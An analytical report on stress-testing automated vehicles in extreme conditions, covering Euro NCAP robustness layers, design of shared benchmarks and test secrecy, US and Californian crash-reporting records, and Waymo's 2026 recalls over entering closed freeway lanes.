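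But a fixed test may be irrelevant to some vehicles. It makes little sense to fail a robotaxi for how it drives in snow if snow is outside its ODD. Fixed tests also encourage makers to prepare specifically for them, as with systems trained on familiar CARLA scenarios. The new UN rules avoid both problems by emphasising the safety case instead of a single performance measure, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains.

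An audit can follow the vehicle's own operational design domain (ODD), and an auditor can ask about a flood even if no regulation mentions one. Audits can also continue after launch. In China, a manufacturer must update its safety case whenever it enlarges its fleet, enters a new area or changes the software. This requirement addresses Koopman's objection that every update may invalidate earlier experience.

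The weakness of a safety case is that somebody has to think to ask about each hazard. Waymo already relied on one when one of its cars drove into the flood in San Antonio. Only a test at 40 mph or a well-chosen question would have revealed that the car might slow down for deep water without stopping.

Audits also require skills that are in short supply. A representative of Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, told IT Times that the industry has plenty of road data but lacks systematic methods for turning it into structured safety evidence. Two makers can also pass an audit with evidence based on different simulators, fog conditions and pass criteria, so an outsider cannot tell which vehicle copes better.

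Regulators can combine the two approaches. Momenta, a Chinese company that obtained permission to test driverless cars in Germany, described a two-stage review to 潘. The German authority first examined the system's design, test plan and safety measures. The second stage, on a track and on roads, included deliberate faults in the steering and speed control, emergency stops, and manoeuvres to bring the car to a safe state. This stage did stress-test the car with failing equipment, but it was for a test permit, and 潘's article gives no results that other makers could compare with their own.

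### How Euro NCAP adds variations to its tests

Euro NCAP relies mainly on prescribed tests, and its standard conditions exclude bad weather. Its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) requires a dry track with very good grip, no rain or snow, visibility above 1 km and wind below 10 m/s. Daytime tests require more than 2,000 lux, and the car must not drive towards or away from direct sun. Laboratories also run some pedestrian tests at night.

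These limits make the tests repeatable, but they also allow makers to tune a system for a narrow set of conditions. In *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, Palao, Schram and colleagues report early trials with four vehicles. Some of the vehicles scored well in the standard test, but their systems responded much less when the scene included a parked car, a few traffic cones or a partly hidden pedestrian.

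Since January 2026 the programme has therefore added variations to its tests, which it calls robustness layers. The frontal-collision protocol has the following layers.

| Layer | What changes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Driver input | A person steers or controls the speed instead of a robot | Track test |
| Movement of the other road user | Speed, acceleration, starting position or direction | Track test |
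| Darkness | 1 lux in tests that normally take place only in daylight | Maker's data; track test on request |
| Headlamp glare | A stationary car shines its lights from the next lane | Maker's data; track test on request |
| Clutter and obstruction | Bins, poles, parked cars and other objects | Maker's data; track test on request |
| Type and appearance | For example, a lorry instead of a car, or different colours | Maker's data |
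| Low sun | Glare in daytime | Maker's data |
| Bad weather | Rain, fog, dirt, ice or moisture | Maker's data |

In one test, an adult pedestrian walks into the car's path from the near side of the road. The carmaker first predicts the result for each combination of speed and impact point, which is where the front of the car would hit the pedestrian if it didn't brake. The laboratory then tests a few randomly chosen combinations. Green means no impact, three intermediate colours earn partial points, and red means the impact is too fast to earn any.

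The maker can also claim that the car copes with particular layers, which are variations on the standard checks. In this test, the pedestrian might walk 3 km/h faster or 2 km/h slower, start 25% closer to the impact point, or cross at an angle. The laboratory picks one claimed layer at random and applies it to the standard checks. If the car does worse than predicted, it fails that layer and the laboratory repeats the test without the layer. If the car fails a layer in two pedestrian scenarios, it is treated as having failed that layer in all of them.

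Random selection keeps the number of tests manageable and makes it risky for makers to claim too much, but it can miss a weakness. Four layers of this kind apply to the near-side pedestrian test. If a maker claims all four and its car has trouble only with pedestrians who cross at an angle, the laboratory has a one-in-four chance of choosing the angled-crossing layer in this scenario.

Euro NCAP also relies on carmakers' evidence for dangerous tests. Laboratories don't normally run the head-on tests, for example, because these tests could damage the car or injure people. Instead, the carmaker supplies simulation results or its own track data for a random selection of cases, and Euro NCAP reserves the right to check them with physical tests.

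Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) gives laboratories exact instructions for clutter, obstruction and headlight glare in case Euro NCAP orders a track test. It places a rubbish bin 2.5 metres from the car's centre line and 1 to 1.5 metres from the pedestrian's path. In the glare test, an oncoming car stands in the next lane with dipped headlights, its front 1.5 to 2.5 metres beyond the pedestrian's path. A second laboratory could reproduce the positions closely, but not necessarily the amount of light reaching the camera, which also depends on the headlights. There are no instructions for rain, fog or snow.

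### What a maker must provide for bad weather

For the weather layer, Euro NCAP relies on its *Field Data Template* (2026), a form in which carmakers describe their own validation. For each kind of road user, the carmaker provides at least three video clips, of three to five seconds each, in which the system correctly identifies the road user in bad weather. The layer covers rain, fog, dirt and ice, but the form doesn't require separate clips for each. Carmakers also report how much of the data came from wet or snowy roads, but the form has no field for rain rate or visibility.

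Makers may leave fields on the form blank if the figures are unavailable or commercially sensitive. The function may work less well in bad weather as long as it doesn't become completely unavailable and the maker can justify the loss. The form's purpose is to check that a maker has made a reasonable effort to validate the system, and Euro NCAP states that it is not meant for comparing makers' figures. This part of the rating is therefore closer to an audit than to a test.

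The clips also test only one component of the system, because they show what it recognises and not whether the car stops in time. The maker declares that the collision-avoidance strategy is the same as in the standard test, but that strategy works less well on a slippery road. A car that just stops for a pedestrian from 50 km/h on the dry track, with a friction coefficient of 0.9, would hit the same pedestrian at about 37 km/h if the coefficient were 0.4.

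Bad weather also has little effect on the score. In the frontal-collision tests with cars and motorcycles, a maker can earn 40 points, of which 4 are for robustness layers. Each scenario divides its layer points equally among the six to nine layers that apply to it. Across all 11 scenarios, the weather layer is worth 0.52 points, or 1.3% of the total.

This small share may not reflect how much weather affects the sensors. In *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, Perez, Aparicio and colleagues tested a car-mounted camera and radar on a track. Darkness clearly reduced the camera's detection rate and accuracy, while none of the tested layers had much effect on the radar. They did not test the weather layer, because Euro NCAP assigns it to road data, but they expect from earlier research that the layers assigned to road data will have a significant effect. They conclude that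 manufacturers can meet most of the new requirements by adjusting software, without better sensors, but this conclusion can't be extended to rain and fog.

Euro NCAP is starting cautiously because laboratories must be able to repeat a test and afford to run it. Palao and colleagues describe a plan for 2029 and later to evaluate ranges of speeds, positions and angles, and then to add light and weather, probably with more simulation. That would make weather more central to the rating, but Euro NCAP would first have to specify the rain rates, visibilities and friction values that the current programme leaves out.

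### An earlier attempt on American test tracks

Between 2019 and 2021, the US Federal Highway Administration tested production cars with driver-assistance functions on test tracks in bad weather. Different cars responded differently, and the same car could respond differently when testers repeated a run. The results are now dated because the cars' sensors and software are several generations old. Like Euro NCAP's results, they concern driver assistance rather than driverless vehicles.

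Variation between runs is still a problem for anyone designing an official weather test. A car that brakes in time in 80% of runs in a certain kind of rain would pass all three runs of a three-run test about half the time, so two laboratories could easily disagree about the same car.

When a car misses its predicted result in a test without a robustness layer, Euro NCAP lets the maker pay for two more runs, and the car passes if both succeed. A car that succeeds in 80% of runs would therefore pass a single check with a probability of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8², or about 93%. The rule is reasonable on a dry track, where a single odd result may come from the equipment. In rain, the variation may come from the car itself, and the rule would hide much of the variation the test is supposed to find. A weather test should count every valid run and report the failure rate, with enough runs to distinguish an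 80% car from a 95% one. With three runs per car, the 95% car would still fail at least once about 14% of the time.

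## Agreeing on a shared set of extreme-condition tests

Regulators and Euro NCAP leave manufacturers to supply most of the evidence on how their vehicles perform in bad weather. Researchers, companies and test laboratories could fill this gap by agreeing on their own set of tests, in which every system faces the same fog, ice and floods. They would first have to settle several questions on which their interests differ.

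### Why companies share so little

*In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, July 2026) reports interviews with nine practitioners at nine companies in six countries. One of them, the managing director of a Japanese company with at most ten employees, said developers rarely share comparable results, sensor set-ups or test procedures. Participants suggested common standards and industry-supported benchmarks that wouldn't require companies to disclose their systems.

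The remark about sharing came from one of the nine people interviewed. Nine interviews can show that a problem exists, but not how common it is. Even if nine randomly chosen practitioners had all agreed on something, up to 28% of the industry could still disagree, at 95% confidence. These nine were not randomly chosen, since the team recruited seven of them through its own contacts. The team also relied on the interviewees' accounts and did not inspect any company's tests.

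In an earlier study, *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed twelve people who worked with crash and near-crash data, each at a different organisation, to learn why companies are so reluctant to share it. The interviewees feared that sharing the data would reveal how their company defines safety, how it builds its machine-learning systems, where its vehicles fail and who might be liable. One said an outsider could learn from the data how all the sensors are designed. Privacy was a smaller obstacle, since most of their companies already blur faces.

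These are weaker reasons to withhold test results than to withhold recordings. A failure rate in fog reveals a weakness, but very little about the software behind it. Sandhaus and colleagues propose shared simulated test platforms, to which companies would contribute dangerous situations without handing over their data. They also propose using universities as intermediaries. They argue that taking part is in companies' own interest, because companies want a say in the standards by which regulators and the public will judge them.

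### Choosing the conditions

A single list of tests would include conditions outside some vehicles' ODDs, but if each company picks its own conditions, hardly any results can be compared. Dividing the set into modules is a reasonable compromise. A system whose ODD includes snow would take the full snow module, and any other system would take a short test of whether it recognises snow and stops somewhere safe.

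The group also needs a rule for excluding scenarios that no vehicle could handle safely. Li and colleagues cite a manual review of 192 crashes generated by AV-Fuzzer, a program that searches for dangerous scenarios. The reviewers blamed other vehicles for 151. In another study, where vehicles were placed at random and moved at constant speed, the other vehicles were at fault in all 1,109 crashes. Anyone who proposes a scenario should therefore have to show that a vehicle could respond safely, given what its sensors could detect at the time.

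Each condition needs several levels of severity, because a system that copes with dense fog may still fail in lighter fog.

### Weighting by frequency or by harm

A test set that includes each situation as often as it occurs on the road is realistic, but it will contain few difficult situations because almost all driving is easy. *Identification of Challenging Highway-Scenarios for the Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2020) rated 67,455 recorded motorway scenarios for complexity, using weights from a survey of 25 experts, and classed only 8 as highly complex. A random sample of 1,000 of these scenarios would contain none of the 8 about 89% of the time.

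A group can instead choose mostly hard cases and weight them by frequency when it calculates an overall score. But the score then depends on how much harm the group attributes to each kind of failure. In a hypothetical example, a vehicle meets dense fog once in 1,000 hours and a flooded road once in 100,000 hours.

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in fog | 2% | 4% |
| Failure rate in floods | 50% | 5% |
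| Expected failures in 100,000 hours | 2.5 | 4.05 |
| The same, counting each flood failure as ten | 7 | 4.5 |

System X is better if all failures count equally, and system Y is better if a flood failure does more than about 4.4 times as much harm as a fog failure. People can reasonably disagree about how much more harm a flood failure does.

The choice matters in real data too. According to *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024), the rate for a given scenario can differ by a factor of 100 to 1,000 between fatal and non-fatal crashes. Frequencies are also uncertain, because researchers often take them from human driving. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) warns that automated vehicles may behave differently and so meet dangerous situations more or less often. A robotaxi company that suspends its service in storms, as Waymo does, also partly controls how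 often its vehicles encounter them.

Myers and Saigol (2020), in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, combine frequency and harm in a pass mark. A regulator sets a tolerable rate λ for each level of severity, such as one serious crash per million hours. If a vehicle meets a scenario e times per hour, the acceptable share of runs with that outcome is

acceptable share = λ / e

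With the frequencies above, a system could have a serious crash in one in 1,000 fog runs, but in one in ten flood runs. The formula is therefore most lenient towards the rarest conditions. The acceptable share of runs with a serious crash also depends on how finely the group divides the conditions. If the group splits floods into ten equally common kinds, each kind occurs once in a million hours, and the acceptable share rises to 100%.

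Myers and Saigol limit this problem with fixed rules that apply regardless of frequency. For example, a system fails if it causes a single collision while all other road users behave reasonably. A group could treat driving into deep water the same way.

Very rare outcomes remain hard to judge under any weighting. Myers and Saigol consider a pass mark of one severe crash in ten million runs. A system exactly at that limit would have a 37% chance of completing ten million runs without a severe crash, so doing so can't show that a system is good enough. Two crashes wouldn't show that it is too dangerous, and by the usual calculation three wouldn't either. Myers and Saigol suggest also counting less serious outcomes, such as how often a car leaves too small a safety margin.

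It seems best to publish the failure rate for each condition and let readers apply their own weights. Myers and Saigol's software makes this easier because it scores saved logs of each run. A group can therefore change the weights or pass rules without repeating the tests, as long as the logs contain the necessary data.

### Giving different sensors the same test

A car with only cameras and a car with lidar and radar receive different data in the same fog, so the group has to decide what should be the same for both.

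| What every system gets | What the test compares | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings from one set of sensors | Software | Shuts out systems built for other sensors |
| A choice from a fixed list of simulated sensors | Software and sensor choice | The simulated sensors may not match those on any real vehicle |
| Exact positions of surrounding objects | Planning | Fog and dirt make no difference |
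| The same physical conditions on a track | Whole vehicles | Cost, and some tests are too dangerous |

CARLA uses a fixed list of sensors and keeps a separate ranking for systems that also receive a detailed map. This works well for research software, which developers can adapt to the list, but a company can't easily do the same with a finished vehicle because its software is built for particular cameras in particular places.

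When testing vehicles, the group should standardise the fog conditions rather than the sensor data. If radar helps a car to detect a pedestrian in fog, that is a real advantage, and a test that removed it would be misleading. In a simulator, each company would have to supply a model of its own sensors, which is the kind of information the interviewees wanted to protect. An independent laboratory could keep the models confidential and compare each one with the real sensor in a fog chamber, because a company could otherwise improve its results by submitting a model that overstates its sensors' performance.

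Track tests do not need sensor models, but they take a lot of preparation. A tester at a testing services company told Song and colleagues that fitting a vehicle with cameras, positioning devices and equipment to read its internal signals can take considerable engineering work.

### Scoring a system that declines to drive

Suppose a group tests two systems on the same 100 fog scenarios. System A drives all of them and crashes in 4. System B declines 60, drives the other 40 and crashes in 2.

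| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios driven | 100 | 40 |
| Crashes | 4 | 2 |
| Crashes per scenario driven | 4% | 5% |
| Crashes per scenario offered | 4% | 2% |

System B fails more often than System A in the scenarios it drives, but less often across all the scenarios it is offered. The first rate matters to a passenger whose car has already set off, and the second to a city estimating how many crashes a fleet will cause. A system that declined every scenario would have no crashes but would be useless, so the group has to report availability (100% for System A, 40% for System B) as well as failures.

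Combining crashes and refusals in one score requires a judgement about how bad a refusal is compared with a crash. System B has 60 more refusals and 2 fewer crashes, so it scores better only if one crash counts as worse than 30 refusals. CARLA's driving score penalises refusals much more heavily, because a car that never sets off completes none of its route and scores 0. If every crash involved hitting one pedestrian and then finishing the route, system A would score 98 and system B 39. System B's score would rise to 69 if it drove the 60 scenarios it declined and hit a pedestrian in each.

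The comparison also depends on which scenarios system B declined. If they were the 60 with the densest fog, and all of system A's crashes happened in those, then system A had no crashes in the 40 scenarios that both systems drove, and system B had 2. If system A's crashes all happened in the shared 40, it crashed twice as often there as system B. Either way, there were too few crashes to establish which system drives better in fog. The 95% interval for crashes per scenario driven runs from about 1% to 10% for system A and from about 1% to 17% for system B.

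To score refusals fairly, the group should make each company state its system's ODD before the test. If system B's stated limit is 100 metres of visibility, declining a scenario at 50 metres is correct, and driving it would be a failure even without a crash. A refusal inside the stated ODD would count against availability. The set should also include clear-weather versions of the scenarios, to expose a system that declines too readily. Stopping halfway needs its own category, because a car that stops in the last open lane, as a Waymo did on Oak Street in San Francisco, has not declined safely.

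### Public or secret tests

Open tests let outsiders find mistakes. Researchers found the programming errors in Bench2Drive's comfort score by examining its code, which outsiders could not have done if the code had been secret. Outsiders can also check whether a scenario is solvable or whether the simulated fog is realistic.

The drawback of a public test is that developers can train for it. Fail2Drive forbids this, but the rule is hard to enforce. Developers can also benefit without breaking any rules when test scenes are close to training scenes. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, found that 89.6% of the test scenes in the first version of NAVSIM lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They divided the data again so that training and test scenes came from different places, retrained four models, and compared the old and new versions of each on 7,941 scenes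 that neither version had trained on.

The three models that use sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower, out of 100, when they had not seen the test locations in training. A model without sensors, which can't recognise a place, lost 1.5 points, so differences between the two training sets may explain part of the drop. But most of the drop occurred at locations the original training drives had passed through. One model, DiffusionDrive, lost 6.9 points at those locations and 0.7 elsewhere. When it had not seen the locations, DiffusionDrive also failed completely in 10.6% of scenes, up from 5.4%.

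An earlier study reached the opposite conclusion after removing Pittsburgh from the training data of one of these models. The model's score didn't drop on a test that partly used artificially re-rendered scenes. Poh and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from the training data of the other two models and tested them on real recordings. Both lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh, but the team didn't test whether the effect persists in re-rendered scenes. A group that records its own fog scenarios is still safest choosing streets that don't appear in public training data.

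Keeping a test secret takes more than withholding the answers, because maps, later images and exact positions can easily leak information, as *Creating Impactful Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2026) warns. According to *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026), the makers of a German driving dataset kept 107 scenarios for a hidden driving test, at least 50 metres from any training scenario, and released no maps, global positions or later sensor data for them. They also cut the areas around the test scenarios out of their published city maps.

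Developers upload their system to a hidden test server and get back only a score. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* reports results from CARLA's official test, which uses secret routes in an unpublished town. TransFuser++ scored 5.6 there, compared with 84.2 on Bench2Drive. Most of that difference probably comes from the secret test's much longer routes, so the comparison doesn't show how much the unfamiliar town and routes lowered the score.

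Scores also leak information about private tests. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) gives the example of the ARC Prize, an AI reasoning competition. By 2024, its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and they acknowledged that developers could end up fitting their systems to those tasks without ever seeing them.

Suppose a team submits 20 versions of a system, the number CARLA allows each month, and each version would pass 80% of all possible fog scenarios. On a hidden set of 100 scenarios, the versions would score differently by chance. If their results were independent, the best would pass about 87 on average, and the team would appear to have improved its system by seven percentage points.

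The AI City Challenge, a yearly computer-vision competition, limits submissions and shows live scores on a random half of its hidden test set. According to *Physical AI Smart Spaces* (2026), it then calculates the final ranking on the whole set and expects the top teams to release their code or enough detail for others to check the results. In the example, scoring on the whole set would reduce the best version's expected score only to about 85%, because the half that guided the choice still counts. Ranking teams on the other half alone would bring it back to 80%.

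A group running a driving benchmark could publish the scoring code, the range of each parameter and a few sample scenarios, and keep the remaining scenarios secret until it stops using them. Outsiders could check the method immediately and the remaining scenarios once they are released.

A hidden server also requires companies to hand over their software, which many would refuse. An independent laboratory could instead borrow a finished vehicle, run the secret scenarios on a track and publish the results without inspecting the software. The vehicle's recordings would still reveal the scenarios to the company, so the laboratory would need to delete the recordings or vary the scenarios for each vehicle within fixed limits.

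### How often to renew the tests

Fixed tests let researchers measure progress over several years, but developers become familiar with them and the tests eventually become too easy, as Bench2Drive has for the best systems. Replacing all the tests each year solves both problems, but then nobody can tell whether a higher score means better systems or easier tests.

A group could replace a third of the scenarios every year and keep unchanged copies of a few older systems to run on both the retired scenarios and their replacements. Suppose these older systems fail in 20% of the retired fog scenarios and 30% of the replacements. A new system that fails in 25% of the replacements is then probably better than one that failed in 22% of the retired scenarios. Using several older systems matters because a single one might have a particular problem with the new scenarios.

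The group should also change scenarios outside the regular schedule, for example by retiring a secret one after a certain number of submissions or adding one after a serious incident. It should avoid changing the scoring rules at the same time as the scenarios. When CARLA introduced version 2.1 of its rules, it kept the routes and scenarios the same, but it still advises against comparing new scores with old ones.

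### Who pays, hosts and decides

CARLA's ranking is free for participants. The CARLA team and the Embodied AI Foundation maintain it with support from sponsors, and it runs on rented Amazon computers. Free entry keeps the test open to universities, but everyone depends on one host. *ETA* (2025) notes that the server was temporarily closed to submissions in December 2024. A second organisation should therefore hold a complete copy of any shared test set, including its secret part.

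Standardisation can also fail when a test takes too long to run. *From Imitation to Exploration* (2024) calculated that a full run on CARLA's long routes would take its developers more than a month. They tested their system on selected 400-metre sections instead, so their results can't be compared with those from the full test. A shared set should be small enough for a university to run, or the host should provide the computing time.

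Sponsors, governments and participants could all pay for a shared test, but each source has a drawback. Sponsors may expect influence, and entry fees can exclude small teams. Government projects end, as the UK's sensor-testing contract did in March 2025. A mixed budget seems safest, with entry fees based on company size and no payer contributing so much that the test would close if it left.

Companies know most about which situations are dangerous, but they also stand to gain from the choice of tests. A company without lidar might argue against testing in dense fog, and one with a good fog record might want only fog tests. Companies could propose scenarios, while a committee in which no industry holds a majority selects them and publishes its reasons. Committee members who see the secret scenarios shouldn't work for companies that take the test.

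Finally, a shared set of tests needs someone who wants the results. MUSICC, the British scenario library for which Myers and Saigol designed their pass marks, had trial users from more than 50 organisations in 12 countries and a process for approving scenarios. But as far as Myers and Saigol knew in 2020, nobody had yet used it in a real test of an ADS. A city that required results before issuing a robotaxi permit, or an insurer that used them to set prices, would give companies a stronger reason to take part than an invitation from researchers.

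### The case against a single standard set

Critics of a standard set can argue that developers would improve performance in the conditions that earn points, such as fog, and neglect unlisted hazards. A good result might also reassure the public more than it should. The practitioners Song and colleagues interviewed already choose tests to suit their system's function, ODD and maturity, and a fixed set could take time and money from that work.

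This argues strongly against using a standard set as the only test, but less strongly against having one at all, because the present variety of tests hasn't prevented blind spots either. Waymo chose its own tests, and its cars still drove into floodwater and past stopped school buses.

The usual proposal is to combine a fixed core of scenarios with a changing set. The core would contain perhaps a few hundred scenarios with measured fog, rain and ice, sensor faults, and rare traffic situations, and would allow comparisons between systems and over time. The changing set would contain new scenarios that developers hadn't seen. If a system fails 5% of the core scenarios and 20% of equally difficult new ones, its developers have probably prepared for the core. The group running the benchmark can check that the new scenarios are equally difficult by testing its older systems on them.

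A committee still has to think of the new scenarios, so the changing part can miss the same conditions as the core. Reports of real incidents can fill some of these gaps. After the San Antonio flood, for instance, the committee could have added flooded roads at 40 mph, with water at several depths. But incident reports arrive only after something has gone wrong, so the group could also give an independent laboratory a fixed number of days with each vehicle to look for failures in any way it likes. The findings wouldn't be comparable between vehicles, so the group should keep them out of the ranking, but they could become scenarios for every system the following year.

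## Reporting results so that the public and other researchers can use them

An incident report can help a committee write a new test only if it describes the conditions in which the vehicle failed. Outsiders rely on research results, companies' published safety data, and official records of crashes and failures. A research paper usually gives the severity of the condition and the number of failed runs, but often for a model that will never be used to carry passengers. Company safety data covers the real fleet, but the company decides what to include. Official records include failures that a company might not have publicised, but only those that meet the legal definition of a reportable event.

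### Why readers need the distance driven in each condition

Suppose two robotaxi companies publish their crashes in fog. All the figures here are invented.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes in fog | 6 | 2 |
| Miles in all conditions | 60 million | 20 million |
| Fog crashes per million miles of all driving | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Miles in fog | 3 million | 0.2 million |
| Fog crashes per million miles in fog | 2 | 10 |

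Company A had three times as many crashes as company B. Dividing the crashes by all miles driven makes the companies look equal, but dividing by miles driven in fog gives company B a crash rate five times as high. This is still weak evidence that company B is less safe in fog, because if the two companies were equally safe there, company B would have at least two of the eight crashes about 9% of the time.

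Both companies must also use the same visibility limit for fog, or one company's figure could include much more easy driving than the other's.

### The US crash-reporting order

In the United States, the main public record of automated-vehicle crashes comes from an order that NHTSA first issued in 2021. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and requires named companies to report a crash if an ADS was engaged during it or in the 30 seconds before it. Companies must report within five days if somebody dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle has to be towed away. Other crashes go into a monthly report if the property damage probably exceeds $1,000. Crashes with less damage are included only if the automated vehicle was the only vehicle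 involved or struck something itself.

The order defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury. A robotaxi hasn't crashed under this definition if it drives fast past road workers without touching anything, or if it stops in front of a flood and blocks the last open lane. The company would have to report the first case if the car also clipped and damaged a traffic cone. Whether a crash was reported is therefore a poor criterion for testers who want to know how cars behave in construction zones.

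NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* lists surface conditions among the contents of the public files, but not weather, though files from before June 2025 have columns for rain, snow and fog. These entries can help a researcher find cases, but they are not detailed enough to reproduce the conditions.

Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the name of the system version, whether the vehicle was inside its ODD, and the written account of the crash. These are among the most useful fields for designing a stress test. Outsiders can't tell whether a crash happened before or after an update if the version is withheld. If the ODD field is withheld, they also can't tell whether the system failed in conditions it was designed for or failed to recognise that it had left them.

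Companies don't have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from the crash files alone, in fog or any other condition. NHTSA itself warns about this, and adds that a company with better data links to its cars may report more crashes simply because it learns of more of them.

In May 2026, after considering fourteen public comments, NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) calls the order "an early-warning mechanism" for finding defects and notes that it isn't currently designed for comparing rates. The agency declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies. It plans to turn the order, which otherwise runs until April 2028, into a regulation.

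### California's reports

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, has long required a report within ten days of any collision that causes damage, injury or death. The report form has tick boxes for weather, light and road surface, so it gives a little more information about crash conditions than a count of collisions would. It doesn't record the distance driven in those conditions.

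For test vehicles, companies have also filed yearly reports of disengagements, in which the system gave up control or a test driver took over. These reports list miles by vehicle and month but not by weather. They also exclude vehicles in commercial service, which now account for most driverless miles. The state's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses the passenger service, separately collects data on trips and miles.

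In 2025, California's DMV proposed replacing disengagement reports with more frequent reports on system failures, hard braking and vehicles that get stuck. The new reports would suit stress testing much better, since getting stuck is a typical failure in a storm. Researchers who combine several years of Californian data should check which rules applied to each report, because a change in the number of events may only reflect a change in the reporting requirements.

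A state law in force since July 2026 provides another record. Police can issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, and the manufacturer must report the notice to the DMV. This record can include violations that cause no collision, but only those that an officer sees and decides to act on.

### Recall reports

A manufacturer files a recall report when it decides that its vehicles have a safety defect. The report describes the defect, the number of vehicles, the events that led to the decision and the remedy. It can therefore include failures that didn't cause a crash. But the manufacturer doesn't have to give the weather at each event, the distance driven or the number of times the vehicle handled the same situation correctly.

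| Record | What triggers it | Weather and road state | Distance in that condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA crash files | A crash, as the order defines it | Broad categories | No |
| California collision reports | Any collision with damage or injury | Tick boxes | No |
| California disengagement reports | A takeover or system failure during testing | Not systematically | Only total test miles |
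| Recall reports | A decision that a defect exists | Only if the manufacturer mentions them | No |
| Company safety data | The company's choice | Rarely | Usually only total miles |
| Research papers | The researchers' choice | Often, though sometimes only as a severity level | Number of runs instead of miles |

### How Waymo's cars kept entering closed freeway lanes

Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones involved several of these records. The June recall, 26E035, is easy to confuse with the flood recall, 26E026, because Waymo filed them about five weeks apart and both covered almost 4,000 driving systems. The closed-lane recall in November is 26E086. News articles can also mix up the records. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) attributes a description of the defect to the California DMV but links to the recall report on NHTSA's website.

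According to the amended June recall report, published by NHTSA, one Waymo drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone in Phoenix on 11 April. Five more did so on 19 April. Waymo's field safety committee began reviewing the events the next day and restricted freeway driving until the company had introduced operational measures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes where work was under way. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, and Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on 8 June.

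According to the report, the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. Waymo updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered a zone. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, and by 29 June every vehicle capable of driverless operation had the new software.

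*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight events involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed freeway lanes, according to Wilkins, but three more cars drove into a coned-off construction zone on 9 November. A day later, another Waymo tried to overtake police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

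The DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways on 11 November. A DMV spokesperson cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones and said these had happened after earlier restrictions and corrective actions, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo then stopped using freeways in its other markets too. On 19 November it filed two recalls, and Rivers reports that each covered 4,488 vehicles. The closed-lane recall had no final remedy yet. The other concerned intersections where police or emergency staff direct traffic, and followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

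### What outsiders could have learned earlier

| Events | Date | Official record that described them | Public by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six entries in Phoenix | 11 and 19 April | June recall report | 18 June |
| Seven entries in the Bay Area | 18 May | June recall report | 18 June |
| Eight entries | 1 October to 6 November | November recall report | Late November |
| Three entries near Burlingame, California | 9 November | DMV statement | 17 November |

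The Phoenix events took about two months to appear in a public record. Crash files couldn't have revealed them sooner, since Waymo reported no collisions in the November events and the June report mentions none. The best earlier sign was Waymo's decision in May to pause freeway driving in several cities (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). Passenger accounts can also alert a regulator, but they rarely contain enough detail for a test. One passenger said that on 18 May the car "started freaking out" where the lanes merged (The Washington Times, 2026).

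Databases that rely on news reports are no faster. *Waymo Recalls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis Over AI Navigation Flaw in U.S* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, is dated 18 June.

Even the DMV's restriction, which applied from 11 November, did not become public until the department announced it on 17 November, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Prompt reporting would have been most useful for the eight earlier entries in October and November, because they suggested that the June remedy had not solved the problem.

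The June report lists 13 events over 38 days, and the November recall covers 11 over 40 days. These similar counts don't prove that the failure rate stayed the same, because the rate also depends on how many freeway closures Waymo's cars encountered. If they encountered 1,000 in each period, the rate hardly changed, from 1.3% to 1.1%. If they encountered 1,000 in the first period and 4,000 in the second, it fell to about 0.3%. Waymo presumably has logs from which it could estimate how many closures its cars encountered, but outsiders don't have them.

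The 24 events are also not all independent, because 15 of them happened on just three days and several cars may have failed at the same closure. A list of closures, with the number of cars that handled each one correctly and incorrectly, would show whether the software had a general weakness or a problem with a few unusual layouts.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the software update from Waymo's December 2025 school-bus recall had worked. Claims Journal reported that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix. Recall reports would be much more useful if they gave the number of failures for both the old and new software in the same test scenarios.

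The June report gives researchers enough to start writing such scenarios. They could use a ramp with closure signs, a lane closed by cones, and the same lane with another hazard that the software must handle at the same time. They would have to guess the speed, light, weather and cone spacing, which the report doesn't specify.

### Company safety data and the RAVE checklist

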